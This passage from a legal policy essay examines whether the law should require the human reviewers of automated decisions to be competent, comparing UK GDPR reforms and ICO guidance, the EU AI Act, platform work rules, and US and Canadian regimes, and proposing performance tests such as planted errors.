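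Lord Knight made the best objection to relying on advice. The minister had said it was best to judge meaningful human involvement case by case. Knight asked how he would do that if he ran an organisation that wanted to automate decisions. He said he would have to hope his judgement was right, and someone might take action against him later if it was not. The minister answered that ICO guidance would clarify some of this and that the government could describe specific cases in future.

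Knight's objection also applies to the amendment he had co-signed. A manager deciding whether a reviewer has the "necessary" competence is guessing too, at least until a court or regulator explains the word. Amendment 110 would have been more useful to the person affected, who would not have had to persuade a judge that competence mattered before arguing that an incompetent reviewer did not count.

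Clement-Jones withdrew Amendment 110, and nobody moved the other two. The debate took place in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote, so this does not show how much support the amendments had. The idea came up again before the bill's Commons committee stage in March 2025, when the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed defining the human in "meaningful human involvement" as someone with the competence and authority to understand and alter the decision. The articles that Parliament enacted contain no such definition.

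### Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR

Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording is new to the statute, although regulators had read a similar requirement into the old Article 22.

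Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions in two situations. A controller that uses sensitive information, such as health data, needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal provision that makes the decision necessary. A controller also cannot make such decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", a public-interest purpose that the law approves in advance. For most other significant decisions, a UK controller no longer needs one of the three exceptions that the EU still requires.

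The safeguards in Article 22C require the controller to inform people about solely automated decisions it has taken about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not describe the person who intervenes.

These changes make the reviewer's quality matter at a later stage, when someone asks for a review of an automated decision. A British bank has less reason than a German one to pretend that a loan officer made the decision, because it can usually automate the decision lawfully and say so. It may still be tempted, since the safeguards cost money. But if more controllers openly automate their decisions, more people will depend on the later review. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the reform makes individuals enforce their rights where companies previously had to justify automation. An applicant who asks for a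 review has a strong interest in who carries it out.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations about when human involvement is or is not meaningful. The minister must first consult the regulator, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Viscount Colville of Culross feared that a government could use this power to accept a nominal reviewer who lacked the competence or time to be an effective safeguard. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that ministers could waive restrictions for systems that people cannot influence in practice.

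A minister could also use the power in the opposite way, to declare that a review by someone without suitable training is not meaningful. Such regulations could differ between lending, recruitment and welfare, and would take less time than a new Act. The UK has therefore rejected a competence requirement for now but kept a fairly quick way to introduce one. This weakens the argument that legislation is too slow and too uniform.

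### What the ICO asks of reviewers

The minister's position depends heavily on the quality of the ICO's guidance. (The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, but its reports still use the old abbreviation.) Long before the Lords debate, the ICO had advised organisations on preparing reviewers. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), it wanted reviewers to learn a healthy scepticism about an AI system's output and to have a sense of how often the system could be wrong. They should also be able to override the system without fear of a penalty. Designers could help by showing a confidence score with each output or explaining what produced a particular result.

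The ICO's more general guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, contained the phrase about token gestures that the minister quoted. Its test was whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has the discretion to alter it. That test covers timing and authority but not the person's ability to judge the case.

The ICO went further in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026. For prior review, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". They should also take account of the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision. These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions remain solely automated. The ICO's example of adequate involvement is a human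 resources manager who looks at the data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) contains a similar list for review on request, with more practical advice. The controller should:

- choose someone suitably qualified;
- give the reviewer all the relevant data that the system used, and any new evidence from the person affected;
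- provide training on what the system can and cannot do, on relevant technological developments, and on risks such as bias and discrimination;
- keep a record of how the reviewer considered the decision.

The controller normally has one month to act on the request, or up to three if the case is complex. The ICO also wants the controller to monitor how often reviewers change decisions.

All this supports the minister's position. She told peers that the statute need not mention qualifications, and about fifteen months later the regulator proposed a standard that resembles Amendment 110 and is more informative. The standard also covers people who ask for a review after being refused a loan, which Amendments 110 and 118 probably would not have done.

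The draft is still weaker than a statutory requirement. The ICO says controllers "must" ensure that human involvement is active, but reviewers "should" be suitably trained and qualified. Like the 2017 guidelines, such advice does not bind a court. The draft also does not remove the uncertainty that worried Lord Knight, because the controller still has to work out what "suitably" means for a particular job.

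The ICO's criterion for prior review is also mainly about the software. A loan officer could know exactly how a credit score works and still misjudge a self-employed builder whose income is irregular. The Spanish agency gives better advice here, since it also asks that reviewers know how the particular kind of decision works in practice. The ICO asks for someone "suitably qualified" to carry out reviews on request, which may cover such knowledge, but the draft does not specify this.

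### The final guidance and the statutory code

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's advisory, reported that the ICO planned to issue the final guidance that summer. The ICO seems to have missed that target. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, and Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, from late November, both still list guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is keeping the previous version available until the new one is final.

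One of the main arguments for guidance was that it is faster than legislation, and the record on this is mixed. The ICO published its draft less than eight weeks after the new articles took effect, whereas the bill went through three versions in three years. But by early December 2026, controllers had been working under the new law for ten months without final guidance on what it requires of their reviewers. Banks could follow the draft in the meantime, but any that wanted to postpone training had an excuse to wait.

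Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a more authoritative document, a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) confirms that the draft guidance will inform the code. Responses to a call for evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, will also inform it. That call closed on 20 November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Arnold & Porter did not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

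A summary of a ministerial letter in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) describes the code as non-binding guidance, with its content left to the ICO because the technology changes quickly. Even so, Arnold & Porter expect that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and that the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. If the code keeps the passage about suitably trained and qualified reviewers, a claimant will be able to cite it and a judge will have to consider it, which is much of what the supporters of Amendment 110 wanted. The code will take longer to arrive, however, because an independent panel and then Parliament must see it first.

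### The ICO's study of employers

The ICO has also gathered some evidence of how well controllers judge their own reviews. Between March 2025 and January 2026 it spoke to about 30 employers that used automated tools for recruitment. They took part voluntarily, according to Society for Computers & Law's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). The main finding was that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. These employers did not realise this or know which safeguards they should have had, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

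The tools typically scored each candidate's suitability from a written application or a skills test. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers had to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand. Most employers therefore believed that the software only supported a human decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report, explains why the ICO disagreed. Employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to read the answers of candidates with low scores.

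The law could therefore treat two candidates for the same job differently. A manager might weigh the successful candidate's answers carefully, which would be meaningful involvement, but reject the other with a click because of a low score. That rejection would be solely automated, so the candidate would have a right to information and human intervention that the employer did not know it had to provide.

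The study weakens the claim that controllers are best placed to decide whether a review is meaningful. These employers presumably knew a lot about recruitment, but most still misjudged what their managers were doing. An employer may know its official procedure better than what its managers do on a busy afternoon with 400 applications.

How much the study counts against guidance is less clear. The ICO says it had long been clear that a rubber stamp was not enough. If so, clear guidance did not prevent the mistake. But participants at an ICO roundtable asked for clearer guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful, so the old version may have been less clear to readers than to the ICO. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites inconsistent human involvement and uncertainty about the law among the reasons for the update. The conversations with employers ended two months before the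 more detailed draft appeared, so they cannot show whether the draft works better.

The ICO also did not compare these employers with others that had to meet a statutory competence standard. Its sample was small, came from one field and consisted of volunteers. Employers that agree to talk to their regulator may be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but some may have volunteered because they used these tools unusually heavily. The study is good evidence that the problem exists but does not reliably show how common it is among British employers.

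It also gives little support to a rule about training alone. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. A manager trained to review all the scores concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The manager had the right training and the power to keep a red candidate in the process, so this employer might well have passed the test in Amendment 110. To make the reviews real, it would have to give its managers fewer applications, or perhaps hide the colours until they had read the answers. Otherwise, it could accept that software rejects the red candidates and give those candidates the Article 22C safeguards. The ICO leaves that choice to employers.

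## Laws that already say who may review

The EU, Canada and the United States already have several legal competence requirements for reviewers, mostly outside data protection law. Some require only that people be competent for their task. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish their moderators' qualifications, and American health insurance rules allow only doctors and other clinicians to issue certain refusals.

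### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the open competence standard with the widest reach. The standard covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include most software for scoring borrowers, selecting job applicants and managing workers. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

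Article 14 deals mainly with the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, gives the current wording. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
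- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

This list sets requirements for a product, although it reads like a syllabus for reviewers. A software company could meet much of it with a clear display and a good manual, whoever the bank chose as a reviewer.

The bank must choose a suitable person. Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough time for each file, or a colleague who understands the model. Amendment 110 in the House of Lords had no equivalent. Article 26(3), however, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has recommended.

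The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a camera feed. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Authorities have most reason to identify people from a distance in these fields, so the waiver could remove much of the protection. A second reviewer also helps less if both have had the same poor training and make the same mistakes.

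None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The legislature delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company leaders, notes that the core requirements stayed the same, although the Omnibus weakened the separate duty in Article 4 to promote AI literacy among staff.

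Systems already in use may stay outside the rules for much longer. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The Omnibus applies this to types of system, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling others of the same design without new obligations. A bank that bought an established scoring system in 2028 might therefore have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent person. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

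### Platform workers

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, including drivers like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam. Article 10(5) requires "a human being" to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for contracts or consent.

Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. Article 10(2) requires these employees to have "the competence, training and authority necessary to exercise that function", which includes overriding decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. Training cannot provide this protection, and the Spanish data protection agency had identified fear of the consequences as one reason reviewers do not challenge software. Article 11(1) gives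 workers a contact person to discuss a decision with, who must also have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The directive does not expressly require competence of the person who closes a driver's account or of the person who reconsiders the closure. For reconsideration, Article 11(2) requires only a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks. A court could treat reconsideration as part of the oversight function in Article 10(2), since that function includes overriding decisions. But a platform could answer that Article 10 is about monitoring the system as a whole, and that Article 11, on individual complaints, mentions competence only for the contact person. National legislatures could prevent this dispute by extending the competence requirement to everyone who makes or reviews such decisions.

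Data protection authorities will enforce these articles as far as they concern data protection, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. They will therefore have to decide what makes a platform's staff competent, and may well apply their conclusions to Article 22 of the GDPR. Workers' representatives can help, because platforms must give them the data protection impact assessment and the results of an evaluation done at least every two years.

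The directive needs national legislation to take effect, and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted such legislation, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report, also lists Lithuania among the countries that met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". It can take those that do not to court. Until Germany passes its law, a driver there generally cannot enforce the competence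 requirement against a private platform, because a directive binds states, not companies.

### California and Canada

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology falls outside this definition if a human reviewer is properly involved. The reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", analyse the output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

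California's rule is close to what Amendment 110 would have done in the UK, but it also requires the reviewer to analyse the relevant information. The trained manager in the ICO's traffic-light example analysed almost nothing about the red candidates, so the manager's review of them would fail California's test.

Like the ICO's draft guidance, the Californian wording is more about software than the decision itself. A regulator could argue that nobody can use a score "to make the decision" without understanding lending, but a business would probably dispute that interpretation.

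Canada requires more training for federal employees when automated systems make decisions with more serious effects. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. Level I covers decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and level IV covers those with very serious, irreversible effects. The directive requires no training at level I. At level II, the department must have documentation on how the system works, and at level III its employees must also complete training courses. Level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify that employees have taken them. At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision.

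The Canadian scale overcomes the objection that a training rule would burden trivial and serious decisions alike. It also gives departments a rough idea of what to do next, which the word "necessary" does not. But the directive is internal government policy, so an applicant who receives a bad decision from an untrained official cannot simply sue for breach of it. Checking that an employee attended a course also does not show that she learned to recognise an error.

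The vagueness of these standards does have practical benefits. If the law requires "necessary competence", a regulator can object to a plainly unsuitable reviewer without waiting for a wrong decision, and an employer cannot prove competence just by producing a certificate. Guidance and court judgments can add detail over time.

### Publishing qualifications

The Digital Services Act of 2022 lets users complain when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This is another open standard, and a loose one, because a qualified supervisor does not necessarily read each complaint. Small companies are exempt.

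Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months how many people they employ to moderate content in each official EU language. They must also publish "the qualifications and linguistic expertise" of these moderators and describe the training and support they receive. The article does not set a minimum for any of these.

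Disclosure suits a legislature that cannot define a good reviewer. Platforms still choose their own reviewers, but journalists, researchers and regulators can compare those choices across platforms. The figures on languages are especially useful because they need no expert interpretation. Disclosure also lets regulators question a platform's staffing without first defining a competent moderator. In May 2024, for example, the European Commission demanded information from the social network X after the company's report showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% and reduced its coverage from eleven EU languages to seven.

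The information on qualifications is harder to use. A platform can write that its moderators receive extensive training, and readers will learn very little. The reports also describe the workforce as a whole, so a user whose account was suspended does not find out who considered her complaint. A similar rule for banks might reveal that one lender gives its reviewers three minutes per refusal and another gives them thirty. That would interest a regulator more than someone who was refused a loan, and a small lender's report might have no readers.

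The Digital Services Act does use prior checks for one group, the independent bodies to which users can take disputes. A national authority certifies a body only after it has shown that it has the necessary expertise. This is practical because there are far fewer such bodies than individual reviewers.

Some platform decisions may also fall under data protection law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that even a recommender system's selection of content could be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR if it has serious consequences for someone. On that view, a trader who depends on a platform for income could be entitled under the DSA to have qualified staff supervise the handling of her complaint, and under the GDPR to a reviewer whose ability the law does not specify.

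### Decisions reserved for clinicians

American health insurers often decide before treatment whether it is medically necessary, and may refuse to pay if they conclude that it is not. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, a federal rule (42 CFR 422.566(d)) requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review any planned refusal on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence, knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, and expertise "appropriate for the services at issue". Until 2024, the rule required only "sufficient" expertise.

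The requirements are stricter if the patient appeals. The reviewer must have taken no part in the original decision and, if the refusal was based on medical necessity, must be a physician. By contrast, the GDPR does not specify whether the employee who approved an automated refusal may also hear the complaint about it.

Unlike the federal rule, which does not mention software, California's SB 1120 prohibits AI and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Under the law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

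Other states have followed with rules of varying strength. Since September 2025, Texas has barred firms that review treatment requests from using automated systems to make adverse determinations, wholly or partly. A Nebraska law in force since January 2026 forbids refusals based solely on an algorithm, which leaves room for the same dispute as the word "solely" in Article 22. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires the insurer's medical director to personally review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

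Reserving these decisions for doctors works well because whether a patient needs an operation is a clinical question, and society already trains and examines doctors to answer it. An inspector can verify a licence in minutes. Doctors also answer to a licensing board that the insurer does not control, which gives them a personal reason to resist pressure to approve bad refusals.

The rules also limit when a clinician is needed. A plan can let software approve treatment and needs a clinician only when it intends to refuse. Lawmakers could set the same limit without requiring a licence, for example by letting a bank automate loan approvals but requiring a competent reviewer for refusals.

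The licence requirement itself is much harder to copy in other fields. No profession trains people to judge whether a bank should lend to a self-employed builder or whether a driver has committed fraud, so a legislature would first have to create a qualification. Requiring a licence also does not ensure that a doctor opens the file, as the reports of bulk denials by doctors at the insurer Cigna suggest.

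### The rules compared

| Law | Who must be competent | In what | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | People who oversee a high-risk system | "necessary competence, training and authority" | The deployer, then national market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people who confirm a biometric match | The same, applied to the match | As above | 2 December 2027 |
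| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10(2) and 11(1) | Staff who oversee automated decisions; the worker's contact person | Competence "necessary to exercise that function" | The platform, then data protection and other national authorities | National law due by 2 December 2026; four states on time |
| California's privacy regulations | A reviewer whose involvement keeps a decision outside the rules | How to "interpret and use the technology's output" | The business, then the state privacy agency or attorney general | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
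| Canada's directive | Federal employees who work with the system | The system's design and operation, in more depth as impact rises | The department, under Treasury Board supervision | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Staff who supervise decisions on complaints | "appropriately qualified" | The platform, then national authorities or the Commission | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 42(2) | No minimum; the largest platforms publish moderators' qualifications | Languages, qualifications and training | The Commission and the public | In force |
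| 42 CFR 422.566(d) | A physician or other appropriate health professional | Expertise "appropriate for the services at issue" and coverage criteria | Licensing boards, then the federal Medicare agency | In force; current wording since 2024 |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | "the specific clinical issues" | Licensing boards, then state insurance regulators | January 2025 |

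Only the American health rules rely on an outside body to test a reviewer's knowledge in advance. Under the other laws, the employer first judges whether the reviewer knows enough, and an authority might check that judgement later. California's privacy regulations and Canada's directive focus on knowledge of the system, while the health rules focus on medical knowledge and do not require the doctor to know how the insurer's software reached its recommendation. A reviewer who has to decide when to trust a machine probably needs both kinds of knowledge.

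### What "necessary competence" leaves undecided

The competence a reviewer needs depends on the purpose of the review. Under Article 14(2) of the AI Act, human oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a reviewer has to do more than notice wrong figures. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with software that selects candidates for interviews. The software's provider treats the results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test.

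It is unclear what a competent reviewer should do next. The numbers are so small that one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal, so the gap may mean little. The provider's threshold does not bind the employer, and the reviewer has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' assessment than on fixed percentages. Overseeing this system therefore seems to require some statistics, some law and knowledge of the job. Article 26 does not specify how much of each the reviewer needs or whether the employer can divide them among several people.

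Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the deployer's duty together with Article 14. Since the legislature thought automation bias important enough to name in the Act, they consider it plausible that deployers must also make reviewers aware of it, as far as deployers control its causes. They add that awareness must be effective, because otherwise a provider could treat a warning in the manual as enough.

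But many causes of automation bias don't depend on what the reviewer knows. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task complexity and screen design, along with training. A bank controls its officers' caseload but usually not the design of their screens. It would have to reduce an excessive caseload if "necessary support" were read broadly, but a narrow reading would let it give each officer an hour's course on automation bias and then assign them 300 files a day.

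The skills a reviewer needs also vary with the task. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, observe that someone monitoring a self-driving vehicle must stay alert for long periods, while someone overseeing hiring or credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could later defend its choice as the best possible. They also expect the uncertainty to deter some small businesses from using AI at all.

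Employers may not have all the information that their reviewers need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a set of questions for checking recruitment systems against the Act. Many such systems contain a general-purpose language model from another company, and that company may not disclose enough about the model for the system's provider to demonstrate compliance. The employer may then struggle to oversee the system, and it cannot train recruiters to recognise weaknesses that the provider does not know about.

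AI agents make the standard still harder to apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) considers the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. A loan officer can learn to question a score, but it is less clear what she would need to know to supervise an agent that gathers documents, writes to the applicant and revises its own assessment several times before she sees the file.

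### Guidelines and standards still to come

The European Commission has not yet supplied the missing detail. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, explain which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The draft is not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

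Under the draft, involving a person in the decision does not stop a system from being high-risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. A bank that adds a loan officer to its process may therefore avoid the GDPR's special rules but remains subject to the AI Act.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise a narrower exception in Article 6(3) of the Act. It covers, among other things, systems that look for patterns in earlier human decisions and are not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the Act does not define proper review or set any standard for the person who does it. Automation bias could lead reviewers to rely on such a system so heavily that its output in effect becomes the decision. The exception matters less for loans, because it never applies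 to systems that profile people, as credit scoring normally does.

European standards may eventually provide more detail. Langer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on a trustworthiness framework, and that an international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was also in development. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

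Even a good standard might not settle what competence a bank's staff need. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The presumption does not cover the duties that Article 26 places on deployers, such as the bank. Regulators could still draw on the standard when judging a deployer, and probably would if they had nothing else.

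### AI Act oversight and Article 22

A bank might hope that a loan officer who satisfies the AI Act would also keep its loan refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities gave this idea some support in their 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act, where they suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.

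Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act does not guarantee that a decision is no longer solely automated in law. They rely on the SCHUFA judgment, which was based on the score's influence over the lending process as a whole. The AI Act's duties concern what the provider and deployer arrange in advance, such as the system's design and the choice of reviewer. A bank could therefore meet those duties by appointing a well-trained loan officer, but if the officer still followed the score, the bank's refusals would remain solely automated in law.

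The text of the AI Act supports them. Article 2(7), as the Omnibus rewrote it, provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, so complying with one is not a complete defence under the other. The 2021 opinion does not really conflict with this, because it said only that qualified oversight *could* ensure respect for Article 22.

It is unclear how often the two laws will produce different answers. The SCHUFA judgment did not concern a lender that had carefully prepared its staff. If regulators interpret "competence" and "support" strictly, an officer who satisfies the AI Act will usually have the ability and time to reach her own view. The two laws would differ most for a bank that satisfied Article 26 with a training certificate and never checked how its officers worked.

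The AI Act also does not require anyone to review each case. A bank that lawfully automates loan refusals under the GDPR's contract exception will still have to appoint a competent person to oversee its high-risk system, but that person might watch error rates and never open an individual file. If an applicant then requests human intervention under Article 22(3), the GDPR does not require the bank to give the case to the person it trained for the AI Act. The bank could assign it to someone in customer service, although it would be sensible to use the person it already trained, or at least to train both.

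If a confusing screen leads the bank's officer to follow a bad score, the refused applicant's claim under the GDPR is still against the bank, not the software company. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company that only supplies a system is not normally a joint controller with the organisation that uses it. The software company does have to design a system that people can oversee, because Article 14 of the AI Act makes this the provider's responsibility.

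The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board have been drafting joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a first draft could appear soon and a final version by the end of the year. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* (2026) list "AI decision-making" among the topics. The guidelines could usefully explain how much weight a data protection authority should give to a deployer's records of staff competence, and what else it needs to see before it accepts that a staff member really made the decision.

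## The case for testing reviewers' performance instead of their credentials

A loan officer's training record shows how the bank prepared her, but not how many wrong refusals she finds. The law could instead require a controller that relies on human review to prove by testing that its reviewers catch errors, and let it employ anyone who passes. A former teacher who had never studied credit scoring could then review loan refusals if she was good at it, while an officer with twenty years in lending could not if he confirmed whatever the software produced. Levitina would add performance reviews to written qualifications, whereas this rule would replace the qualifications.

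A performance rule measures what the law wants from a review, while a certificate is only indirect evidence of ability. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, so a course that an officer passed five years ago may be poor evidence of how she works today. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and treat who is qualified to do it as an open question. A performance rule would also spare the legislature from inventing a qualification for work that has none.

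### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest measure of a reviewer's performance to collect is the override rate, the share of automated outputs that the reviewer changes. The controller's logs usually contain it already, but it can be badly misleading.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applications, 50 of them wrongly. Reviewer A overrides 50 refusals at random. Because 5% of all the refusals are wrong, A corrects about 2.5 errors and approves about 47.5 loans that the bank was right to refuse. Reviewer B overrides 40 refusals, 35 of which were wrong.

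| | No reviewer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 0 | 2.5 | 35 |
| Detection rate (share of the 50 errors corrected) | 0% | 5% | 70% |
| Correct refusals overturned | 0 | 47.5 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 95 | 20 |

Reviewer A nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, and the bank would do better with no reviewer than with A. A manager who looked only at override rates would miss this, because A overrides decisions only slightly more often than B.

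*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software review, compares a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as not reviewing, whatever the official process is. This test would expose the employee who clicks "confirm" a thousand times, but not Reviewer A, whose 5% override rate matches the software's 5% error rate.

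*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. The theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from his or her readiness to object, while the override rate mixes the two. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer overrides, F is the share of correct refusals that the reviewer overrides, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Reviewer A overrides 5% of both wrong and correct refusals, so d′ is zero. Reviewer B overrides 70% of wrong refusals and about 0.5% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.1. A legal test would need both shares, because anyone can catch every error by overriding everything.

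Low override rates are just as hard to interpret. Spanish police use the VioGén system to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites this figure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. It also accepts that the figure may reflect trust in the tool. If the other 5% were overrides, the officers had the same override rate as Reviewer A, but they could have been as good as Reviewer B or better.

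A good reviewer of a good system will mostly leave its outputs alone. Baum and Laux argue that a person who watches and deliberately does not intervene still contributes something, because she would have stopped a defective output. The controller cannot tell from a log of overrides whether she would have done so, and has to give her a defective output to find out.

### Planted errors

Airports already test the performance of their luggage screeners on the job. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals. Screeners have to react, and they learn at once whether they caught the threat. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for keeping reviewers alert, and notes that it also produces data on how well they perform.

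*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing judgement in science, which begins by establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference, and introducing one known change. A bank could build a planted case in the same way. It might take an old application that two senior officers agree it should have approved, replace the personal details, and add the arrears of someone with the same name. The software refuses the altered application, and the refusal joins the reviewer's ordinary queue. If she confirms it, the bank knows what she overlooked, because it changed only one thing. The bank should also track her decisions on files that the software refused correctly, so that she cannot score well by overriding every refusal.

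The protocol also compares performance under neutral instructions with performance when people know they are auditing. A bank officer who finds the false arrears when her manager asks her to look for errors, but misses them in her routine work, probably knows enough about lending and may instead need fewer files to review.

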